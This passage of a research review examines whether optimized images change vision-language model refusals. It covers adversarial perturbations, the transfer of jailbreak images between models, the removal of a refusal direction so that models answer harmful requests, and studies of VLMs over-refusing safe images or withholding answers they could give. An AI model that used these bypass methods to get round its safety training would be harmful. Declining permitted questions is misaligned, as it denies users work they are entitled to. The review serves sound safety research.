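The published counts of toxic replies are also only indirect evidence about refusal, since a reply can be free of abuse because the model refused, answered politely or wrote something irrelevant. The counts don't include unaltered images either, so it is unclear how many toxic replies the prompts alone caused. That number could be large, since raising the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 128/255 did not increase the count for ordinary CLIP.

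Malik and colleagues also tested images containing visibly harmful writing and generated pictures. These attacks succeeded 62.4% of the time with ordinary CLIP and 48.1% with the largest robust encoder. That is a drop of less than a quarter, whereas the number of toxic replies to the perturbed images at 64/255 fell by almost three quarters. A robust encoder should still respond to plainly visible content. Even the smaller drop may partly reflect the robust model being worse at reading text. It correctly answered 24.3% of questions about text in unaltered images, compared with 44.1% for the model with ordinary CLIP.

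### What the perturbation does to the encoder's output

Malik and colleagues (2026) concluded that the harmful signal is already present in the vision encoder's output. This has to be true in a model like LLaVA, where the language model receives information about the image only through that output. Their comparison of the visual tokens for perturbed and original images is more informative. With ordinary CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.53, and it rose to 0.71 when they added random noise to the perturbed image. The noise also improved the captions from almost useless to about as good as those of robust models under attack. In their own robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without added noise.

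A person can still recognize a skull through a moderate amount of random grain, so if adding grain undoes most of an attack on ordinary CLIP, the attack probably did not depend on a clearly visible shape. It could still have depended on a very faint one, since noise could hide that from people as well. Malik and colleagues made these measurements on attacks that spoil captions, and perturbations that change refusal may behave differently. But the result fits the earlier finding that ordinary CLIP lacks perceptually aligned gradients.

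Some VLMs use several encoders, and making one of them robust may not be enough to make optimized images legible. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the model with the largest robust encoder had a caption score of 93.2 under attack at 4/255. When Malik and colleagues added an ordinary CLIP encoder, the score dropped to 18.1. The perturbation could evidently work through the weaker encoder, so an image optimized against the combined model would probably look like grain.

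### Does the model read the writing?

The writing that Wang and colleagues saw could be there because the model reads it. It could also be a side effect of the perturbation budget, which favours strokes and edges. Or the viewers could be seeing letters where there is only texture.

There is good evidence that text in an image strongly affects CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that irrelevant text pulls the encoder's output towards the meaning of the words and away from what the picture shows. It traced this effect to particular components of the encoder, and simple interventions on them made VLMs better at answering questions about images with misleading text.

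*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that text in an image draws CLIP models' attention away from the actual object, and that adversarially trained CLIP models are still sensitive to it. If adversarial training makes an encoder ignore grainy noise but not text, adding writing may be one of the most effective changes that fit within the perturbation budget.

The last column of the table from Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. Their models answered questions about text much better than models with TeCoA or FARE encoders, for which they report no writing in the optimized images. But the TeCoA and FARE encoders also took smaller images, which makes text harder to read, so image size may explain part of the difference.

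In one case, a model may have read the first word of the target sentence in the image and taken it for part of a sign. The photograph showed a motorcycle by a road, and the attack was meant to force an output beginning with "Sell your stocks". At 8/255, the model with FARE wrote, "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road." But the perturbation was also designed to make "Sell" more probable as output, so the language model may just have fitted that word into a caption.

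The low success rates do not rule out that the model reads the writing in the images. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the chosen sentence. If a model read "Sell your stocks" across a picture of a motorcycle, it could sensibly report that someone had written about stocks on the picture, and this would count as a failure. The attacks did affect the captions, since the caption score for the version trained at 8/255 fell from 107.8 at the smallest budget to 37.0 at the largest. Researchers could test for reading directly by asking the model to transcribe any text in the image. They could also replace the optimized writing with typed words at the same contrast and check whether the model responds the same way.

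The budget could make a pattern look like ink even if no model reads it. For a small perturbation, the change in the quantity being optimized is approximately

Σ_i g_i δ_i, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

where g_i is the gradient for colour value i and δ_i is the change to that value. The sum is largest when δ_i = ε · sign(g_i), so every value should move by the full ε, however small its gradient. Suppose that the gradient fades across six neighbouring pixels, with values of 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. With a budget of 16 levels, the best changes are +16, +16, +16, −16, −16 and −16, so the gradual fade has become a hard edge. A limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation would preserve the fade, because the best changes would then be proportional to the gradient.

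This is only an approximation, because real attacks take many small steps. It can explain why an optimized pattern has sharp strokes, but not why the strokes would form part of the chosen sentence. Wang and colleagues also used the same budget against ordinary CLIP and did not report any writing in those images.

Wang and colleagues knew which sentence to look for, and people who know the answer easily find it in an ambiguous pattern. Even people who don't know it can appear to agree with a machine if the test is too easy, as Dujmović and colleagues' dispute with Zhou and Firestone showed. Wang and colleagues published pictures for only one of the six, and wrote cautiously that the images "seem to contain at least partial representations" of the sentence.

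A simple, fair test would be to show the images to strangers and ask them to type whatever they can read, or at least to match each image to one of the six sentences, where guessing would be right one time in six. The best explanation at present is that the model reads the writing, since that accounts for both the content of the writing and the difference between models. But if strangers could not pick out the right sentence, there would be no writing to explain.

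## Do these images work on other models, and what does that show?

Suppose a skull on a loaf makes one VLM refuse to give baking advice because the model has learned that skulls go with poison. Other VLMs have probably learned the same association, so the image should make them refuse too. An adversarial input is said to transfer when it works on a model it was not optimized against. An accident of one network's weights should not transfer, so trying the image on other models may help distinguish a real concept from an accident, but the result also depends heavily on whether the image was meant to change which requests a model will answer or what it recognizes in the image.

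### Jailbreak images rarely transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 new ones they released. They optimized each image to make a model give harmful and useful answers to a set of requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers. An image optimized against a single model always worked on that model, for many different requests. It did not work on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

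Optimizing an image against eight models at once did not make it work on other models. Each of the three images made this way worked on all eight of its models but on none outside the group, and each took about as many steps to make as an image for a single model.

The optimization took fewer than 500 steps whether or not the language model had been through safety training. A model without safety training has little refusal to remove, so this result is a reason to doubt that the images worked mainly by removing something specific to refusal. They may instead have forced a certain kind of answer.

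The exceptions were close relatives of the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues took VLMs that started from identical parts, including the connector (the component that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model), and trained some of them on extra data. An image optimized against the original raised the relatives' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the original. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. After three passes instead of one, the score was about 40% with the attack and 30% without it. An image optimized against eight close relatives together worked almost perfectly on most of the others, but never on a relative whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

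Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images may not transfer because the optimization has too many possible images to choose from. The short text strings that transfer between language models have roughly 10^100 possible versions, while a 512 by 512 pixel image has about 10^1,900,000. One image might therefore contain a separate attack on each of eight models, which would explain why optimizing an image against eight models was no harder than against one. The researchers say only that they failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts, and note that other optimization methods might have given different results.

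### Two networks that agree on every image

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a more specific explanation, based on where an attack acts. Suppose that a network turns an image x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the same information in a different arrangement. An invertible matrix Q relates the two, so that the second network's internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The matrices cancel, and the two networks give the same output for every image:

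(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

An altered image is still an image, so it must have the same effect on both networks. Now suppose that an attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · Qδ

The change is now w · Qδ, which generally differs from w · δ.

For example, suppose two networks each store two numbers for an image, how harmful it looks and how bright it is, and output the harm number. The first network stores harm first, and the second stores brightness first. An image that looks more harmful raises both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises only the first network's output, because the second network stores brightness there.

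For large networks, Gupta and colleagues calculated what happens if Q is a random rotation (or reflection). They took the most effective δ of a given length, which points along w, and divided its effect on the second network by its effect on the first. This transfer ratio is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is 0, so the second network's output is as likely to move the wrong way as the right way. The average size of the ratio, ignoring its sign, is about

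√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, a common size for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 0.012, so about 1% of the effect remains. The chance that at least 10% remains, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

The researchers acknowledge that real networks do not differ by random rotations. The mathematics also does not apply directly to jailbreak images, because a picture is an input to a VLM. If two VLMs computed the same function, every jailbreak image would transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input to the language model inside a VLM, and that an image is more like an electrode in the brain, because it arrives as vectors that do not correspond to any words. Each VLM produces those vectors with its own connector. Training on photographs makes two VLMs give similar answers about photographs, but an optimized image may produce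 vectors that no photograph would, and nothing in training makes the two models respond similarly to such an image.

### Testing the explanation

The prediction held for image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly worse on networks they weren't made for. Perturbations of internal activations did much worse on those networks, although those at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

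For language models, the attacks placed optimized vectors in front of the request instead of words. These vectors rarely worked on independently developed models, even ones that used vectors of the same length. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that had each received different further training. The internal vectors of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. However, the strength of the attacks varied a lot from one run to the next.

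The tests covered 16 VLMs similar in design to LLaVA. A string of text optimized against two of them worked on many of the other 14, where success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. It seemed to work better on models that shared a language model with the original two, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. Jailbreak images had failed to transfer even between models of the same family, but the text's success shows that the models were not generally resistant to attacks optimized on other models.

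Gupta and colleagues then looked for the point at which images stop transferring. They gave the VLMs 100 ordinary pictures and compared the vectors at several stages. Just after the connector, no two VLMs represented the pictures similarly. By the last layer, the vectors were again highly similar among VLMs that shared a language model. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred. This suggests that the connector is the main obstacle, which fits the earlier finding that a different first stage of connector training was enough to block transfer. However, the researchers did not show that any actual picture would produce the optimized vectors in several VLMs.

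The tests also covered only VLMs built by adding an encoder and a connector to an existing language model. Models trained on text and images together from the start may differ, although an earlier study also found poor transfer between some of them.

### Images that change what a model sees

Perturbations that make a model misidentify what an image shows transfer to other models much better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) optimized images against publicly available CLIP models and tested them on widely used VLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Most of the perturbations had a budget of 8/255.

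One test used eight photographs of famous historical events, altered so that CLIP would match them with the phrase "fake news". Asked whether the photographs were authentic, Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5%, Grok 4.2 97.5% and an image-editing version of Gemini 100%. Another test used portraits of ten celebrities, each altered to resemble another of the ten in CLIP's representation. Four VLMs failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended one in 22% to 54%, so the alterations prevented correct identification more reliably than they produced the intended answer.

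These attacks make the model misidentify what an image shows, and its answers follow from that mistake. They don't act on its safety training, but they can still change whether it refuses. The Gemini image editor refused every request to make a new picture of a public figure from an unaltered photograph, and accepted every such request for computer-generated faces. When the researchers altered photographs of public figures to resemble the generated faces, it accepted 86% of the requests. Presumably the model's rule about public figures was unchanged, and it accepted these requests because it failed to recognize the people in the photographs.

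This is good evidence that the refusals depended on recognizing a public figure, but most of it comes from the unaltered pictures. The model refused ordinary photographs of celebrities and accepted ordinary-looking faces of nobody in particular. The adversarial images also show that small changes can disrupt this recognition.

These results are consistent with Gupta and colleagues' distinction. CLIP models and the encoders of commercial VLMs learn from similar pictures and captions, so they should compute similar functions of an image, and a change to the pixels should affect them similarly. The language model then receives a plausible description of the wrong thing, which it can process normally. A jailbreak image like those Schaeffer and colleagues made has to push the language model into unusual behaviour, and the exact vectors may matter for that. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the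 transfer to low-level visual representations that different models share. Neither group tested the same commercial models with both kinds of image, so this explanation is the most plausible one but is not established.

### Whether legible patterns transfer better

If transfer depends on what models perceive in common, the patterns that transfer might also be easier for people to recognize. Several groups have noticed this. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined perturbations that had failed on commercial VLMs and found that they were spread almost evenly over the image and lacked clear detail. Depending on the model and the type of attack, 6% to 76% of the replies to failed images were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". The models had detected something odd but did not identify it as the intended object. *VEAttack*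 (2025) found outlines of fruit and word-shaped marks in the sky in perturbations designed to transfer, but no recognizable content in those aimed at a known encoder. The transferable perturbations were also larger, which would make anything in them easier to see.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed observations. It describes single patterns that disrupt CLIP models when added to any photograph. A pattern optimized against one encoder reduced the accuracy of nine other encoders by an average of 48%. Drawing on 16 encoders raised this to 69%, and 64 raised it to 76%. The patterns also became clearer, and many looked like buildings with nonsense lettering between them. A likely reason is that the quirks of single encoders cancel out when a pattern has to work on many, leaving what they have in common.

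But CLIP's labels did not match what people saw. When Huang and colleagues added a pattern to photographs of scenes, the most common label was "cheese factory", and for photographs of food it was "cheese plate". CLIP was limited to a fixed list of labels each time, and the list for scenes included many buildings while the list for food had none.

VLMs, which can answer freely, gave descriptions closer to what people saw. In the published examples, they often described the altered photographs as book or album covers and made up garbled titles. LLaVA also mentioned a building in what had been a photograph of a river and mountains. People and VLMs agree most about the lettering, which makes sense because these models have all learned to read.

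Text may also help some jailbreak images transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an image with text-like patterns partly transferred to other VLMs, while one without visible structure worked mainly on the model it was made for. This is an exception to the earlier failures, but the effect on commercial models was modest. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied with 32% of harmful requests on average, up from 20% without an attack. Cui and colleagues argue that many VLMs respond to the same text-like cues because they all learn to read text. But the two images differed in more than legibility, and nobody has shown that the letter shapes themselves cause the transfer.

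Ordinary text in a photograph can also make a perturbation less effective. Zhang and colleagues needed a budget of 32/255 to make VLMs misidentify medicine boxes with prominent lettering, and even then the models often mentioned the real name. When they altered the photograph in a screenshot of a news article but not the text, the attack failed on every model they tested. Reading appears to be one of the more robust abilities that VLMs share.

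### What transfer can say about refusal

Suppose the loaf with the skull makes five other VLMs refuse to give baking advice. If all five also describe a skull when asked what the picture shows, they perceive the same thing but may refuse for different reasons. One might treat the skull as a sign of poison, while another might decline because it cannot tell whether the picture shows food. A VLM without safety training might also describe the skull and still give the baking advice.

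If the pattern contains the word "poison" instead, the models might read it and respond much as they would if the user had typed it. The transfer would then show that all the models can read the word and respond to it cautiously, but not that safety training had taught any of them to look for signs of poison in pictures.

If the other five models give the baking advice, the skull may still have represented something meaningful in the first. In the example with two stored numbers, the added 1 increased the first network's measure of harm, the quantity its output depended on, but had no effect on the second network's output. So the image might have no effect on a second copy of the model, trained from different starting weights, even if the pattern was more than a bug in the original. To find out what the pattern represented in the original model, a researcher has to look inside it.

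## What inside a model produces refusal, and can an image be built to match it?

When a model refuses a request, its activations must differ somehow from when it answers. A researcher who knew that difference could check whether the skull on the loaf produces it, regardless of what people see in the picture. Most work on this question uses text-only language models. A VLM contains one, so those results are a natural place to start.

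### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations at the point where the request has ended and the reply is about to begin. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

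r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer. Averaging removes most of the variation in topic and wording within each set, leaving what separates the two sets.

This difference might be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so Arditi and colleagues tested it in two ways. In the first test, they removed the direction from the model's activations. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activations are

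h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, (5, 5), and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r̂, so the subtraction doesn't change what the model stores in other directions. With the component along r̂ removed, the models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. In the second test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused them.

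This is much stronger evidence of a cause than anyone has for a shape in an optimized image. But we can tell little from the direction about why a model refuses, because requests about poison and about fraud can both produce it. To learn what refusals depend on, we need to find out what produces the direction.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model's representation of harm is partly separate from its refusal. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, describes how the direction one finds depends on where in the text one takes the averages. Averages taken after the end of the request give the refusal direction, while those taken at the request's last token give a clearly different direction, which represents whether the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues reported this separation in 2025.

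A model could therefore register a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request that it does not register as harmful. For the loaf, a researcher should measure both the harm direction and the refusal direction. If the skull raises only the refusal direction, the model is declining to give baking advice without treating the question as harmful, and its refusal does not show that it has detected poison.

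A single direction may also be too simple a model of refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites several groups, including Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) and Piras and colleagues (2026), that describe multiple safety directions or "concept cones". A cone contains every mixture of a few directions with positive weights, such as 2v₁ + v₂ or v₁ + 5v₂. If refusal works like this, two images could cause it through different directions, and the average direction r might be a poor match for either.

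Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a model's internal representation of harm affects refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, into individual features. They then found the features that mattered most for refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were among the most important for all seven categories. The researchers called these refusal features and called the rest, which were specific to certain categories, harm features.

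They then suppressed the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features. As a control, they suppressed random sets with 100 times as many features.

| | Fall in refusal features, Gemma | Fall in refusal features, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |

The reply also became much less likely to begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. Llama still refused most of the time, as expected if the harm features lead to refusal through the refusal features. The pattern was less clear in Gemma, where harm features may also affect the reply more directly.

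The comparison with random features probably makes the effect look somewhat cleaner than it is. Yeo and colleagues searched for harm features only among those most closely aligned with the refusal direction, so suppressing a harm feature may have removed a little of that direction by itself. Random features would not have this advantage. The search would also have missed any harm features that point elsewhere.

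### Following refusal back to a request about hugging

Yeo and colleagues started with requests that a model refuses. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, started with harmless ones and asked what would tip the model into refusing. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and measured refusal as the component of the activations along the refusal direction at layer 15, just before the reply. Then they computed how that number would change with the activations at layer 5:

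g = gradient of (r̂ · h₁₅) with respect to h₅

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature j at layer 5 a direction d_j. The score g · d_j estimates how much strengthening that feature would increase refusal. The researchers added up each feature's scores over all the tokens of the request and looked at the features with the highest totals.

One request was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers with friendly advice. The three highest-scoring features respond to sexual content, sexual violence and domination, in that order. The lowest-scoring features, which would make refusal less likely, respond to social gestures, farewells and greetings.

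To check the scores, Lee, Breck and Arditi added the "sexual content" feature to the model's activations while it read the request. The model refused on the grounds that it could not generate sexually explicit content. When they added the refusal direction itself, the model refused with more general remarks about consent and cultural differences. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, a "scam" feature scored highly, and adding it made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had smaller effects on the refusal measure.

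The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the refusals because, as a commenter on the work pointed out, a model may first decide to refuse and then write a justification. The study was also short. It used three requests that the researchers wrote to be close to the borderline and a layer they chose arbitrarily.

This is very similar to asking what a recognizable image shows. Optimizing an image to raise refusal uses the same kind of gradient, but traces it further back, through the vision encoder to the pixels. The text study produces a list of features instead of a picture. The list is easier to test, because researchers can look up which texts activate a feature and add that feature alone. With the loaf, the viewer has to supply the label "skull", and nobody can be sure of adding the skull without also adding some grain.

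In the text study, the score g · d_j does not depend on whether the feature is active in the request, so some related methods multiply it by the feature's activity. "Sexual content" ranked first because adding it would make the model refuse, even though the model had read the request as innocent. Similarly, an image of a skull on a loaf may show what could make a model refuse to give baking advice, but not necessarily what makes it refuse requests in ordinary use.

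A researcher could also run the text method on the loaf, computing the gradient at the visual tokens of the original photograph to see whether features for death or poison rank highest. They would then add those features without changing the photograph. If the model refused, it would be reasonable to conclude that the idea viewers see in the optimized image can cause refusal. The features would need checking first, since an autoencoder trained on text may describe visual tokens badly.

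### Harmless images also point towards refusal

VLMs often get little safety training with images, so a refusal direction found with text may not mean the same thing for a picture. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) investigated this in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, using models from the Gemma, Molmo, InternVL and Qwen families. They computed the direction from text alone, asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images, and strengthened whatever component the activations had along the direction.

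At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction partly carries over to images. But the models also began to refuse many safe images. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them.

This was because the activations for both safe and unsafe images aligned strongly with the refusal direction. To measure how well the direction separated the two kinds, D'Incà and colleagues took the average cosine similarity to it for unsafe images and subtracted the average for safe ones. The difference was close to zero. Images in general seem to add a common component to the activations that happens to overlap with the refusal direction.

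A made-up example shows how to correct for this. Suppose that any image adds 6 to the activations' component along r̂, that unsafe content adds another 1, and that safe content subtracts 1. The totals are 7 and 5, both positive, so both images appear to warrant refusal. An image with no content would score 6. Subtracting that leaves 1 for the unsafe image and −1 for the safe one, so the sign now distinguishes them.

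D'Incà and colleagues did the same with whole activation vectors. They averaged the activations for 128 randomly coloured images and subtracted this average from the activations for each real image, a step they call centering. They then strengthened refusal only where the centered activations still pointed towards it. The table gives the share of images that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Safe, no steering | Unsafe, no steering | Safe, not centered | Unsafe, not centered | Safe, centered | Unsafe, centered |
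|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% | 18.2% | 4.0% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 7.3% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% | 11.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 10.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 97.9% | 2.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% | 22.9% | 5.3% | 66.4% | 0.6% | 51.1% |

Centering greatly reduced refusals of safe images, with the largest drop in Molmo2. It worked almost as well with 8 coloured images as with 128, which suggests that the images do share a common component. But centering also reduced refusals of unsafe images in every model except Gemma 3, and in the two Qwen models it narrowed the gap in refusals between unsafe and safe images. Some of what centering removes must therefore have been helping those two models refuse unsafe images, or at least refuse more images of both kinds.

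A large component along the refusal direction is not enough to predict that a VLM will refuse. In the columns without steering, safe images have a large component along this direction, yet the models almost never refuse to caption them. Presumably the later layers respond only to departures from this constant amount.

The optimized photograph of the loaf should be compared with the original photograph, using the same question. An ordinary photograph of bread may also point strongly along the refusal direction, so finding this in the optimized photograph would not show that the skull is responsible. Even an increase over the original could come from a stronger version of the general image component, with no contribution from anything that looks like a skull.

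### Changing the direction in a VLM

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied refusal in VLMs answering harmless questions about photographs. When given an instruction to abstain whenever the image did not clearly support an answer, the models declined many questions that they had answered without it. For each layer, the researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for questions that a model still answered from the average for those it now declined. They then suppressed or amplified this direction.

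The results below are for POPE, a set of questions that tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture.

| Model | Declined, no change | Declined, suppressed | Declined, amplified | Wrong, no change | Wrong, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 56% | 1% | 65% | 3% | 33% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 4% | 1% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 36% | 10% | 40% | 9% | 5% |

The direction affects whether these models answer, and changes to later layers had more effect than changes to earlier ones. Gupta and Chakraborty also found that when the models declined, corrupting the image still changed the score they gave the first token of that reply, so they were still using the picture.

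They conclude that the models could see the answers but withheld them. This looks right for Phi-3 Vision, since suppressing the direction raised its correct answers from 55% to 85%. The evidence for Qwen3-VL is less convincing. Its correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but its wrong answers rose by even more, so in many cases declining was reasonable.

The direction in this study also relates more to caution about evidence than to harm. Experiments by Suresh and colleagues suggested that an instruction to be careful can produce refusals when there is nothing harmful to detect. The result shows that a direction can control whether a VLM declines, but not that the direction Arditi and colleagues found in text controls refusals of harmful images.

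Harmful combinations of image and text may be a harder case. Lee, Shu and Xiong found that directions that detected such combinations almost perfectly in VLMs did not control whether the models refused them. In Phi-3 Vision, by contrast, answered and declined questions overlapped heavily along the direction, but changing it still changed the model's behaviour.

### Images that change refusal

The interventions so far edit a model's activations. An image can produce a similar result from outside the model, and some researchers have tried to use this to make models safer. In *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimized a "Magic Image" to accompany every request. They wanted it to make a model resist more jailbreak prompts while refusing fewer borderline requests. These are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how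 to kill a Python process (a running program).

They did not aim at an internal direction. They collected suitable refusals for the jailbreak prompts and suitable answers for the borderline requests, and adjusted the image to make both more probable:

L = λ₁ L_jailbreak + λ₂ L_borderline

Each L is small when the model gives the desired replies a high probability, and the two weights add up to 1. The table shows average results for a version of LLaVA.

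| Image sent with the request | Borderline requests refused | Jailbreak prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 36.7% |
| Plain white | 10.5% | 45.3% |
| Optimized, starting from white | 5.7% | 62.2% |
| Plain grey | 12.6% | 39.3% |
| Optimized, starting from grey | 4.6% | 64.5% |

Plain images already changed the results, so each optimized image should be compared with the plain one it started from. Optimization still helped a good deal in LLaVA by this comparison. In InternVL2.5, most of the drop in refusals on one set of borderline requests came from adding any image at all. Refusals fell from 51.8% with no image to 12.1% with a plain white image and 6.6% with an optimized one.

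The two columns also change in opposite directions. An image that added the same amount along one refusal direction for every request would make the model refuse more of both kinds or fewer of both, so the optimized image's effect must have depended on the request. It might, for example, have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Part of the effect may come from how Xia and colleagues scored the replies. They counted borderline refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but counted a jailbreak prompt as resisted whenever the reply contained nothing harmful. An image that made the model apologize less and go off topic more would therefore improve both scores. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because in their checks on ordinary requests the replies stayed fairly close in meaning to the originals.

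Xia and colleagues describe the changes in their optimized images as nearly imperceptible. They also made perturbations to add to ordinary photographs, for requests that come with their own picture. On a set of harmless requests of this kind, refusals fell from 14.7% to 0.3% in LLaVA and from 12.1% to zero in Qwen2-VL with these perturbations, which were also nearly invisible. The researchers did not ask viewers what they saw, but a change that people can hardly notice is unlikely to contain a shape they would agree on, such as a padlock or a warning sign. A shape like that might have given us a clue to how the images worked.

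Other images have come closer to matching an internal direction. Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) found in *VISOR++* that optimized images can reproduce much of the effect of steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's activations), including the effect on refusal. They do not report whether the images are recognizable.

An image can therefore change refusal a great deal without showing anything people would recognize. When a skull appears in an image that makes a model refuse, the skull may be unnecessary, because faint changes like those Xia and colleagues made might have been enough.

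Refusal may still depend on something a person could picture. Xia and colleagues used models with ordinary vision encoders, and images optimized through such encoders tend to look like grain whatever the objective. With a robust encoder, the same two sets of requests might produce an image with recognizable content.

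## Does refusal depend on what an image shows?

A researcher can test whether a skull makes a model refuse by sending an ordinary, unoptimized picture of one, keeping the request the same and counting the refusals. Controlled experiments like this bear on the last two steps from a picture to a claim about refusal, namely that the visible content affects whether the model refuses, and that it does so in ordinary use because of safety training. Two large studies from 2026 used unoptimized images, and one rejects the other's main conclusion.

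### Eight image conditions and three requests

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They combined each of 472 harmful intentions with three requests and eight image conditions, which gave about 11,300 inputs per model. One request stated the harmful intention outright, another asked something harmless and unrelated, and the third was neutral and asked for detailed steps to perform whatever activity the image showed. The image conditions were no image, a white canvas, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request as typed, handwritten or poster-style text.

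When the request was openly harmful, the image made little difference to most models, and five of the ten refused over 90% of the time in every condition. When the request was harmless and came without an image, no model refused more than 6.1% of the time. Adding an image of a harmful scene raised refusal rates, but nine of the ten models still refused less than 26% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% of the time.

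Even these figures overstate the effect of harmful content in the picture, because ordinary photographs caused refusals too. The published rates, averaged over the ten models, are as follows.

| Image sent with a harmless, unrelated request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| White canvas | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 7.2% |
| Ordinary photograph | 13.9% |
| Harmful scene | 18.0% |
| Typed harmful text | 29.2% |

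Adding an ordinary photograph raised the refusal rate by about 11 percentage points over the rate without an image, and harmful content raised it by only about 4 more. In two models, ordinary photographs caused slightly more refusals than harmful scenes did. Harmful scenes made the most difference in Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 8.8% of the time with ordinary photographs and 24.8% with harmful scenes. Some of the refusals with ordinary photographs may have come from the mismatch between picture and question, since a model might reply that the picture does not contain the answer. Li and colleagues did not sort the refusals by reason.

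A well-trained model should answer a geography question even when it comes with a violent picture, because the picture does not make the question dangerous. A low refusal rate here therefore does not show that the models overlook harm in pictures.

### When the request depends on the picture

The neutral request is a fairer test, because the picture determines what the user is asking for. With this request, refusal rates across models ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% for harmful scenes, averaging about 65%, and from 61.7% to 100% for typed harmful text, averaging about 88%. Depicted content probably matters a good deal in this set-up, though less consistently than written content. The exact effect is hard to judge because Li and colleagues give no refusal rate for ordinary photographs with this request.

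In the captioning experiment by D'Incà and colleagues, the request was always the same and only the picture changed. When the researchers strengthened refusal along the direction found in text, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers. The content of the picture therefore affected refusal, at least when refusal was strengthened in this way.

A picture can also be harmless alone but worrying when paired with a request. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) asked three models to judge the safety of inputs that included pictures that were unsafe only when paired with a particular request. When the models got 60 of these pictures without the request, they judged only 5, 4 and 23 of them unsafe. The numbers were almost the same when the request was to describe the image. These results are for verdicts, not refusals, but refusal probably depends on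 context in a similar way. A skull on a bottle matters a lot if the user asks whether they can drink the contents, and hardly at all if they ask who designed the label.

### Harm that a model notices but does not act on

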